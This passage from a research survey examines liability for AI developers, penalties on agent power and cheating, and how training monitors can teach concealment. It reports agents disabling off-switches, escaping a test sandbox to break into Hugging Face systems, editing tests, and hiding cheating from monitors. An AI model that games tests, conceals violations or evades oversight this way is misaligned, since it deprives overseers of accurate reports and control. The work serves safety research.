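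Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in March 2025 but was losing billions of dollars a year, so its ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These finances date from mid-2025 and change quickly.

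Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that other problems matter more, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. He predicts that the chief executives of OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, it also counts against other remedies that rely on developers' fear of losing money.

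*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) considers much larger harms and reaches the opposite conclusion. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If an AI system helped someone release a similar virus, a developer worth $300 billion could pay less than 2% of the cost. The two conclusions differ mostly because they concern different disasters, and a company that can pay for a $20 billion accident may still be judgment-proof for a pandemic.

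The same company could also be judgment-proof for a deliberate violation. If exceeding a cap on AI development would earn it $50 billion, and the authorities would catch one violation in ten, only a fine of at least $500 billion would deter it, and a company with less than that in assets could not pay. Friedman thinks the first company to sell a highly capable system could gain an enormous advantage, so a gain of this size is plausible.

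### Charging developers before a catastrophe

A court cannot collect trillions of dollars after a disaster, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed collecting some of the money earlier. Under his plan, courts would add punitive damages when an AI system caused a smaller harm related to an uninsurable one. Suppose a kind of failure has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $10 million a year to the expected harm. Because the smaller accident happens on average once every ten years, courts would have to add $100 million to each award to cover that risk.

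Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to Weil's plan. It would require a major change in legal doctrine and might be unconstitutional. Some catastrophes may have no related smaller harms. Courts would estimate the connection between smaller harms and catastrophes inconsistently. The signal to developers would be so noisy that they might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. One reply is that any plan to charge developers in advance requires estimating the chance of something that has never happened, and under Weil's plan courts at least wait until a related failure has provided some evidence.

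Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee each time they train a large model. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $10 million. The estimate would come from a survey that pays people more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted, which is meant to reward honesty. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee and make sure that most respondents were independent. This would reduce deliberate bias, but honest experts could still be wrong by a factor of 100.

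The fee would also have to depend partly on how careful the payer is. The American government once charged nuclear plants for similar protection at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. Trout points out that this gave operators no reason to be more careful once they had chosen the size of a plant.

### Sharing the cost of a catastrophe

Friedman proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay the full cost, the rest of the industry should be liable for the remainder, with riskier companies paying more. American states already run similar funds to pay the customers of failed insurers. Since each company could lose money through another's carelessness, companies would have reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards.

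The main objection is that a company might take more risks if other developers were going to pay. Friedman replies that they should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. The company would then lose as much as it does now, and the other developers would cover the rest instead of the public. He is less certain that bankruptcy is always desirable, since a failing company's staff and technology might go to a more reckless competitor. In that case the other developers could pay sooner, and the company would have to repay them over time.

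The proposal is weaker in how it measures risk. Friedman suggests using computing power, model size and AI revenue. A developer could make its models much safer without changing any of these, so its share would stay the same, much like the fee for a nuclear plant. Rivals would also need to see inside one another's companies to monitor them properly, which they may resist. Even the combined wealth of the industry might not cover a $16 trillion disaster.

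Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors would put money into a fund and receive yearly payments from developers. If a specified disaster occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go toward the damages. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of the fund a year and would demand a further 8% to 12% for taking such an uncertain risk. Developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

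Even the larger amount is only 0.4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. According to an article in AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The bonds are also meant to make developers safer by tying the rate each developer pays to an independent safety rating. But a developer with $100 million of coverage would save only $4 million a year by cutting its rate from 14% to 10%. Leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, according to the same article, so this saving is unlikely to change their behavior much.

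Someone also has to decide when the disaster has happened. Paying out after a measurable event is faster than waiting for a court but less accurate, because the disaster that occurs may not meet the rule's definition. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after a specified technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability. Investors would also probably lose money on the bonds just as AI shares were falling. Some could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but this would add to the cost.

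### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Shavell's result suggests that compulsory insurance would make developers more careful only if insurers could tell which ones were careful, which at present they mostly cannot. CSIS reports that insurers do not know which models their customers use, how they manage them, or whether the safety measures they describe exist. In response, more than 60 insurers asked in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from future policies, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of coverage, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

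Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it is not very encouraging. CSIS credits insurers with shaping the security measures that companies adopted, but finds that in about 20 years insurers never developed a good way to verify those measures. Insurers could charge more for risk without doing much to reduce it. To avoid repeating this with AI, CSIS proposes that governments license independent organizations to check whether companies meet agreed safety standards.

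Trout thinks insurance could still reduce the risk if the law required it only for catastrophes. A single specialized insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, would cover a few large companies. Because it could lose a great deal on each one, it would have a strong reason to inspect them. No developer could meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Requiring coverage for routine accidents as well would achieve less, because developers already lose customers when their products fail in ordinary ways.

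A specialized insurer would still have to learn how to judge the danger of systems that have never caused a catastrophe. If its inspectors could do this, a regulator could use the same inspections to decide whether a developer may train or release a model, regardless of how much the developer could pay.

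## Penalizing an AI system's power only when it is noticed

Insurance, bonds and licenses act on the company that develops an AI system, but a developer can also penalize the system itself during training. In reinforcement learning, a system (called an agent) tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, and training adjusts it to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. A power penalty is a deduction from this reward that grows with a measure of how much the agent could bring about. For example, an agent that fixes software might lose some reward if it gives itself administrator access to every machine on the network.

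The effect of penalizing power depends on how the developer measures power and when the penalty applies. A program can compute the penalty at every training step, or the developer can apply it only when a monitor notices excess power.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at how well an agent could pursue goals other than its own. The designer picks a set of these auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then did its best to achieve goal i, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

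Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The agent then receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for its actual task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale(s) can be the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅), which turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could already achieve.

Suppose the agent has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 to it if it does nothing. Taking administrator access would raise these values to 16 and 14, a total change of 10, or half of the original 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper's tests, the agent's penalty is 0.67 × 0.5, or 0.335. If the access would add only 0.3 to its task reward, the agent does better without it.

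*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* includes this method, attainable utility preservation, as a way to limit power. The formula penalizes both losses and gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals. Penalizing gains discourages the agent from hiding from its operators to avoid shutdown. A switched-off agent cannot achieve any goal, so if doing nothing leads to shutdown, hiding greatly increases its abilities. When Turner and colleagues tested a version that penalized only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch.

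At each step, the method compares the agent's action with doing nothing from that point on. If it instead compared the outcome with a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, to avoid being penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. But comparing afresh at each step limits the method's use as a cap, because it penalizes the agent for changing its power, not for having it. An agent that starts out with administrator access receives no penalty for keeping it.

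The formula can also miss power that an agent gains after a delay. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns one point per step, and each point counts for 99.6% as much as one a step earlier. Disabling the switch at once has a value of 250, and doing nothing has a value of 249 because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the agent would lose 250 if it were switched off. Turner and colleagues fix this by using a model of the environment to compare what happens over several steps. With nine steps of foresight, their agent behaved well in all five of their small simulated environments, but without foresight it still disabled the switch.

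Too strong a penalty stops the agent from completing its task. When λ was above 1, agents never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode (one attempt at the task) and any chance to pursue the auxiliary goals.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures power without referring to goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to future states, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions could carry about those states. In a fully predictable environment, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can choose between, so an agent that can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits.

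Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an agent's empowerment in 2016, but Turner and colleagues object that the measure depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. Heitzig and Potham (2025) write in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that empowerment is also hard to compute. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates it from text records of what an agent observes and does. The paper treats high empowerment as a sign of a capable agent, so penalizing it might make an agent worse at its job.

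Empowerment counts outcomes whether or not they matter, which is a more serious problem for a cap. An agent that can set a screen to any of a million colors has about 20 bits of empowerment, while one that can only decide whether to switch off a power grid has one bit. A cap of 10 bits would stop the first agent and allow the second.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals instead. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining any one of them has log₂ k bits of power. They designed the measure for humans, whose power they want AI systems to increase. A developer could in principle apply it to an AI system, but would still need a list of goals that matter. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, empowerment and two goal-based measures were correlated but agreed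 on the best situation only about half the time.

### Penalties at every step and penalties on detection

If a program computes the penalty at every step, Becker's probability of detection, p, is 1 for the kinds of power the measure covers, and the deduction only has to exceed the gain. For kinds of power the measure omits, p is zero, and raising the penalty weight λ does not help because it multiplies a penalty of zero. Training may then steer the agent toward those kinds, much as taxpayers choose the kinds of evasion that are hardest to find.

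Such penalties can work very well when a program can check the rule. In *RLVP* (2026), agents doing system administration and customer service tasks lost reward for breaking rules, such as a ban on repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on results solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the penalties broke no rules in almost 100% of episodes and still completed most of their tasks. But a program that recognizes a repeated request is much easier to write than one that recognizes excess power.

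A developer can also limit an agent's power before it acts. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines this power as the set of tools available to the agent in a given situation. A separate model predicts which tools could lead to an unsafe state and removes them from the list shown to the agent. If the tool for changing the firewall is removed, the agent cannot use it to disable the firewall, however much reward that would bring. This prevents the action without a penalty, but only if the model predicts the danger.

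A training monitor instead inspects the agent's actions or written reasoning, and the developer reduces the reward when the monitor flags an excess. A monitor may detect kinds of power that nobody wrote into a formula, but it will miss some violations, and how many it misses can depend on how the agent behaves.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine a penalty on every action with feedback from observed harm. Their method applies to an agent in use, not in training. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a safe default action. After each action, the system adjusts the strength of the penalty:

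new λ = λ + η(loss − α).

Here the loss is a number from 0 to 1 for the harm observed, α is the average loss the user will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss will not exceed α, even in an adversarial environment, but the proof covers only observed losses. If 20% of actions do harm and the system detects a quarter of those, the recorded loss is 5%, so with α at 5% the system will not tighten the penalty.

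### What p, f and w mean in training

Becker's terms have rough equivalents when a penalty depends on a training monitor.

| Becker's model | Training |
|---|---|
| Gain, g | Extra reward the agent earns by exceeding the cap |
| Detection probability, p | Chance that the monitor flags the excess |
| Fine, f | Reward the developer deducts after a flag |
| Wealth, w | Largest deduction the training method can apply |

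An agent in training has no assets to exhaust, so the developer can set the penalty f to any number, but its effect may still be limited. If the developer only withholds the reward for the task, the agent can lose no more than its gain, which is rarely enough to deter a violation. Many training methods also clip or rescale extreme rewards to keep learning stable, so a huge deduction may have no more effect than a moderate one.

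The threat of a fine can deter a firm even if the authority never imposes it, but a training penalty affects the agent only when the developer applies it. Suppose the agent exceeds the cap in 10,000 episodes and the monitor flags an average of one excess in 100,000. The agent then has about a 90% chance of never receiving the penalty, and if it never does, the penalty's size makes no difference. Becker's argument for combining rare detection with very large fines therefore fails here, even though the agent cannot go bankrupt.

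Training can also produce concealment in an agent that does not fear the monitor or even know about it. If the agent exceeds the cap in several ways, training reinforces the ways that the monitor misses, because those still earn reward. Hochberg compares this to natural selection but notes that mutations are random, whereas training moves behavior toward higher reward. Training can therefore create hidden violations as well as preserve them.

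The penalty stops when training ends, and any restraint after that comes from what the agent has learned. Researchers at OpenAI warn that a model may behave well only when it believes someone is monitoring it. Agents already in use can also be sanctioned, but in the simulations of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the most heavily sanctioned agent continued its behavior despite the sanctions.

### When a penalty favors concealment

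Hochberg's model concerns cheating on tasks, not power. An agent receives a series of tasks, some of which are impossible. On each one it can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task is impossible. Cheating counts as concealed if the monitor detects it less often than open cheating, whatever the reason.

Completing a task, or appearing to, earns a reward of 1. In the main example, 30% of tasks are impossible. Honest work lowers the payoff by 0.05, cheating lowers it by 0.01, and concealing the cheating lowers it by another 0.02. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating.

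Without a penalty, open cheating pays 0.99 and concealed cheating 0.97, so hiding is a waste. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, open cheating pays 1 − 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.09 on average, and concealed cheating pays 1 − 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.87. Concealment pays more than open cheating whenever

D − d > c,

where D and d are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating and c is the cost of concealment. In the example, the difference in detection is 0.80 and the cost is only 0.02.

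The penalty works on tasks the agent knows it can solve, because honest work earns a reward of 0.95. On impossible tasks, honest work earns nothing and the agent learns to cheat secretly. Withholding the reward would be enough to prevent this only if the monitor caught more than 97% of concealed cheating.

An agent often cannot tell which tasks are impossible. If it thinks a task has probability u of being impossible, the expected reward for honest work is 0.95 × (1 − u), which is less than the 0.87 for concealed cheating once u exceeds about 8%. A slight doubt is therefore enough to give cheating the higher expected reward, even on tasks the agent could have solved.

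In the example, the share of episodes the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, but the agent ends up cheating secretly in 30% of episodes. Someone who saw only the monitor's records would probably think the penalty had worked.

### The fine that removes concealed cheating

The developer can fine the system as well as withhold its reward. Concealed cheating yields 0.87 on average and the monitor catches 10% of it, so to deter cheating the fine must be more than 8.7 times the reward for completing a task. Becker's g/p gives the same result. Concealed cheating has a net gain of 0.97 if undetected, so the total loss on detection must exceed 0.97/0.10, or 9.7. The withheld reward accounts for 1 of this and the fine for the other 8.7.

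False alarms increase the fine needed. If the monitor also flags a share m of honest episodes, the fine f must satisfy

f × (d − m) > 0.87.

With a 5% false alarm rate, the penalty must exceed 17.4 times the reward. If the monitor flags honest work at least as often as concealed cheating, no penalty will deter concealed cheating, because an honest agent would incur it at least as often.

The developer also has to know d, and cannot work it out from the monitor's flags alone. If the monitor catches 1% of concealed cheating instead of 10%, a fine of 8.7 is too small, and the developer needs one above 96 even without false alarms. A larger fine also increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating.

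Adding monitors may be better than raising the fine. Three independent monitors that each catch 10% of concealed cheating would together catch 27%, and the necessary fine would fall from 8.7 to about 2.6 if they raised no false alarms. But monitors often have the same blind spots. An agent whose violations all fall within a shared blind spot loses no reward, however many monitors there are.

### Applying the model to power

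Hochberg does not model or measure power, so applying this result to power is an inference. The inference is reasonable to the extent that the result depends only on rewards, costs and detection.

Suppose administrator access would raise an agent's reward on a task by 0.3. The monitor flags the agent 90% of the time if the agent takes the access openly, and 10% of the time if the agent disguises it, which reduces its reward by 0.02. The developer doesn't change the task reward, but deducts a power penalty after each flag.

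| Power penalty | Average gain from open access | Average gain from hidden access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| 3 | −2.40 | −0.02 |

A penalty between about 0.33 and 2.8 makes open access unprofitable but leaves hidden access profitable. A developer who tested the penalty only on agents that did not try to hide their access would set it far too low.

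Hochberg describes an incident that shows how cheating and power can overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a shared message board. Some agents disguised commands they had run, but Hochberg says the incident does not establish that training against a monitor taught them to do this.

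Power also differs from cheating in ways that could change the result. Some kinds of power, such as heavy use of computing resources that the developer meters, are difficult to hide, so even a moderate penalty might be enough to deter violations. But power is also useful for legitimate work. In Hochberg's model, the penalty restores honest work on tasks the agent can solve, because cheating adds little there. Extra access might help an agent even on those tasks, so it could benefit from hiding excess power in many more situations. The model also assumes that detection probabilities stay fixed, which would be wrong if a violation gave the agent enough power to interfere with its monitor.

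### Removing the reward or paying for honest reports

A developer can make cheating worthless whether or not a monitor detects it, rather than rely on a penalty alone. If an agent rewrites the tests that check its code, for example, the developer can lock the test files and score the code on tests the agent never sees. Alternatively, the developer can keep the penalty but also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. The table shows what each action earns on average in Hochberg's example, after costs.

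| Action | Penalty on detection | No reward for cheating | Penalty plus reward for reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Reporting an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the reward makes concealment pointless, so the developer does not need to know how often the monitor misses cheating. But cheating may decline slowly, since an agent that cheats and gains nothing loses only 0.01 or 0.03. Developers also tend to fix the flaws their monitors reveal, and the remaining flaws may be those that allow hidden cheating.

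To apply this to power, the developer would have to design tasks so that extra access earned nothing. This is feasible if the access is useful only for cheating, but much harder if it would help the agent do its job.

Rewarding the agent for reporting that a task is impossible works when the agent knows this to be true and the reward is above 0.87. To collect the reward, the agent might also report that a solvable task is impossible, so the developer has to check some reports and give no reward for false ones. With a reward of 1, checking just over 5% of reports is enough to deter false reports on tasks the agent is sure it can solve.

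More checking is not always better. If the developer checks 20% of reports, concealed cheating is the agent's best option when it puts the chance that a task is impossible between 8% and 35%, because an honest but mistaken report might get no reward. Checking about 14% removes this range, but the agent then reports every task it thinks is more than 8% likely to be impossible, including some it could have solved. The best rate also depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer usually does not know.

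The timing of the reward for reports also matters. Hochberg trained small neural networks on the example. When the penalty and the reward began together, the networks in half of 100 runs were still cheating secretly after 8,000 rounds of training. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting. This may be because, when both begin together, the agent settles into concealed cheating before it has tried reporting often enough to learn that reporting is worthwhile.

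A developer worried about an agent's power could similarly reward it for reporting that it cannot finish a task within its permissions. According to Hochberg, OpenAI began expanding its scoring after the July incident to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These rewards encourage an agent to stop before it commits a violation, unlike the reduced fines that regulators offer to violators who report themselves.

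### Checking the result with a second monitor

A fall in flags can mean that the agent has stopped cheating or that it has learned to hide. Hochberg proposes telling these apart with a second monitor that the developer never uses to train the agent or to choose between versions of it. If the second monitor catches concealed cheating more often, with probability d′, it should flag more episodes than the training monitor does. The expected difference is

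(d′ − d) × the share of episodes with concealed cheating.

In the example, the second monitor catches 60% of concealed cheating and the training monitor catches 10%. If concealed cheating occurs in 30% of episodes, the second monitor flags 18% of episodes and the training monitor flags 3%. If the agent had stopped cheating, neither would flag any. An audit of about 50 episodes has an 80% chance of revealing the difference between the monitors' flag rates. If the second monitor caught only 30% of concealed cheating, the audit would need about 190 episodes for the same chance.

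The comparison assumes that the two monitors detect open cheating and raise false alarms equally often. Otherwise their results could differ even if the agent hid nothing. Matching results do not prove that the agent is honest, because methods that evade one monitor may also evade the other. An agent might also recognize the audit and behave well during it.

The second monitor stays useful because no penalty depends on what it finds. OpenAI seems to apply similar reasoning more widely. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, from probes of a model's internal activity to human responders. According to Hochberg, the company leaves the training reward unchanged when these monitors flag an episode, to avoid selecting for concealment. In Becker's terms, it sets the fine at zero to keep the probability of detection from falling. However, training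 may then continue to reward the misbehavior the monitors have found.

Detection may become harder even without such penalties. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements in basic training helped models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they wrote. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. A penalty large enough to deter one model may therefore be too small to deter its successor.

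Training can also improve detection. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The training does not use a monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less monitorable.

### Evidence from 266 training runs

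In experiments, language models trained against monitors have sometimes stopped the penalized behavior and sometimes continued it in forms the monitors missed. These experiments did not measure the costs and detection probabilities in Hochberg's conditions, so their results are only loosely consistent with the model.

Hochberg also reanalyzed published results from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study in which language models learned to write code. The models earned reward for passing a visible test and lost reward according to the score of a probe, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Hidden tests checked whether the code really worked. A large gap between the share of solutions that passed the visible test and the share that passed all the tests suggests that a model was writing code just to pass the visible one, though it does not prove deliberate cheating.

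The main analysis covers 266 runs with penalties of three strengths. The table adds 29 runs without a penalty for comparison.

| Strength of penalty | Runs | Runs with a gap above 30 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 86 | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 13 (14%) |

Large failures were rarer at higher penalties, which is evidence against the view that penalizing detected misbehavior usually backfires. The result is consistent with Hochberg's model, in which a large enough fine stops concealed cheating as long as the monitor catches some of it.

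But a low probe score was a poor guide to behavior. In 119 of the 266 runs, the model ended with a low score, but 75 of those runs had gaps above 10 points. Hochberg then ran the same answers through the model from before the training and looked at the probe's scores. This check flagged 52 of the 119 runs, including 42 with gaps above 10 points. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 still had gaps that large.

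All 33 came from runs that did little to keep the model close to its original version. Of the runs that passed both checks, 27 had stronger limits on change, and none of these had a gap above 10 points. Limiting how far training can alter a model may therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty, although the sample includes only two base models and the same cutoff did not suit every probe.

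In the 266 runs, the penalty applied from the start of training, so the runs do not show what happens when a developer adds a penalty after discovering a failure. Hochberg chose the numbers in the theoretical model for illustration and says nobody has tested whether the model's conditions apply to large language model training.

Training may also end before concealment spreads. In the simulations with small networks, concealed cheating typically took over on impossible tasks after 250 rounds of training when the agent initially tried it about 1% of the time. When the agent initially tried it only 0.1% of the time, this typically took 18,450 rounds, and in 7 of 20 runs concealed cheating had not taken over after 20,000. The delay was much shorter with a different training algorithm. If the same holds for power, whether a penalty produces restraint or concealment may depend on how soon an agent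 happens to find a way of gaining power that the monitor misses.

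## Whether AI agents respond to the threat of sanctions

A penalty during training can change an agent even if the agent did not expect it. After training, the threat of a sanction can deter an agent only if the agent expects the sanction and weighs it when deciding what to do. Experiments published in 2026 tested this on agents built from language models, and the results varied widely.

### Crime and punishment in a simulated town

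*Guardrails Between Agents* describes a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. The agents could talk, work and vote. They could also punch or intimidate one another, steal, and set fire to buildings, all of which the researchers counted as crimes. Each agent took one turn per simulated hour.

A victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. In one version of the town, the chance of proving a report matched police figures from New South Wales in Australia, such as 49% for intimidation and 21% for theft. In the other version, a shared record held a digitally signed entry for every action, so any report that matched a real crime succeeded. Each version ran five times, for 48 simulated hours each time.

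| Total over five runs | Proof from witnesses | Proof from the shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proved | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

The shared record had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs. The agents in those runs had also read that a reported crime was always proven, so the drop may have come from the announcement, the proof or both. Part of the drop could also be chance, because runs with identical rules varied a lot.

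The agents that received sanctions mostly kept committing crimes. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour. Eight sanctions were followed by no further crime from the same agent, but seven of those came just before the run ended. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86% of the crimes. Its profile, the written description of its character, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid.

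The paper credits the fall in crime to the other nine agents, whose crimes dropped from 28 to 11. But the totals imply that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107. Because Anchor is so erratic, this 15% fall is only weak evidence that certain proof restrained it even slightly.

The penalty was also too small to deter an agent that weighed expected gains and losses as Becker's model assumes. Intimidating someone earned 80 points of influence, a score that raised an agent's pay, and a proven report lost the offender 210 points. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with the shared record and 34 with witnesses. Intimidation would have been unprofitable only if the penalty exceeded about 240 points with the record and 500 with witnesses. Anchor's persistence therefore does not prove that it would have ignored a large enough penalty.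 In an earlier round, however, removing the effects of influence did not clearly reduce crime, which suggests that Anchor was following its profile rather than pursuing points.

That earlier round also showed that sanctions depend on reporting. Agents could report crimes only at the police station, and they reported 10% of them. Under these conditions, both versions with sanctions had more crime (267 and 260) than a version with no enforcement (191). Offenders also committed crimes against agents that had reported them, which could discourage reporting in a longer simulation. Such retaliation may be specific to this town. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents played a game in which they could pay to punish others for contributing too little to a common pot. Whether an agent was punished in one round had almost no relation to whether it punished others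 in the next.

Prevention worked much better than sanctions. When the shared system refused crimes before they took effect, it blocked 341 attempts over 18 runs and no crime took place. But the agents had no means of attacking the system, and the system could not stop harm done through permitted actions, such as sending a misleading message.

All of this evidence comes from one model and, in effect, one offender. The researchers chose Grok because a Grok town had been the most violent in another company's earlier project. Two of the three authors designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed the rules that blocked crimes, so they have an interest in showing that prevention works. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which reduces this concern but does not replace an independent test.

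### Telling an agent that someone will check

Ozer and Nti (2026) applied theories of human crime to agents that write code in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave each agent 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a function for checking palindromes had to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the agent to follow the specification, leave the test file alone, and pass all the tests, which was impossible to do honestly. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty one.

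In half of the attempts, the instructions added that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

| Model | Cheated without the auditor | Cheated with the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Kimi responded strongly to the auditor. It tried to cheat 26 times out of 60, instead of 57 out of 60. But Ozer and Nti added Kimi and Gemini after finishing their preregistered test. In that test, which covered the other five models, the auditor's effect was not statistically significant once they corrected for testing several hypotheses.

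DeepSeek and Qwen noticed the auditor. Among the attempts in which they cheated, the share that included reasoning about detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen, yet neither cheated measurably less. In one case, Qwen edited the test file after reasoning that a human auditor would understand why. These agents could foresee being caught but had no reason to mind.

The agents' instructions mentioned an auditor but no penalty. In Becker's terms, they raised the probability of detection (p) and left the size of the penalty (f) unstated. An agent that assumed nothing would happen if it was caught had an expected penalty of zero, even if it was certain to be audited. The results are therefore better evidence about how agents react to being watched than about how they react to punishment.

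In a separate comparison, some agents worked under a threat of shutdown. Among the three models that cheated in the registered test, the cheating rate was 67% with the threat and 68% without it. The threat pressured agents to succeed rather than punishing them for cheating, so the comparison doesn't show whether a threat to punish cheating would deter it. Telling the agents that they had already failed repeatedly had more effect, raising the rate to 86%.

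A clearer instruction ended the cheating. When Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority over a conflicting test, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. This may show that agents obey rules once they know which one takes priority. But the instruction also removed most of the gain from cheating, because an honest report now counted as an acceptable result.

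### Telling an agent the size of the fine

A third experiment, in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), did state a penalty. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants for a company. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

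When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added to the prompt that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, which leaves a violation profitable unless detection is certain. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, which makes a violation unprofitable at any detection probability above one-third, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

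Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the day-care centers in Haifa, where lateness rose after a small fine was introduced. The comparison fits Gemini well. It treated the rule as binding when the prompt stated no penalty, but when the prompt added a weak one, it weighed the fine against the gain from breaking the rule, and the gain was larger. An operator might get better compliance from such a model by leaving a small fine out of the prompt. Smaller changes in other models could be due to chance, because each combination of model and prompt had only 25 trials.

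Grok 4.1 Fast also complied more often when told that another company had been fined. With a prompt that described the rule neutrally and the fine as small and unlikely, this information raised compliance from 8% to 92%. The contrast with Anchor suggests that Anchor's indifference to sanctions came more from its profile than from anything common to Grok models, although Anchor ran on a later Grok model in a very different setting.

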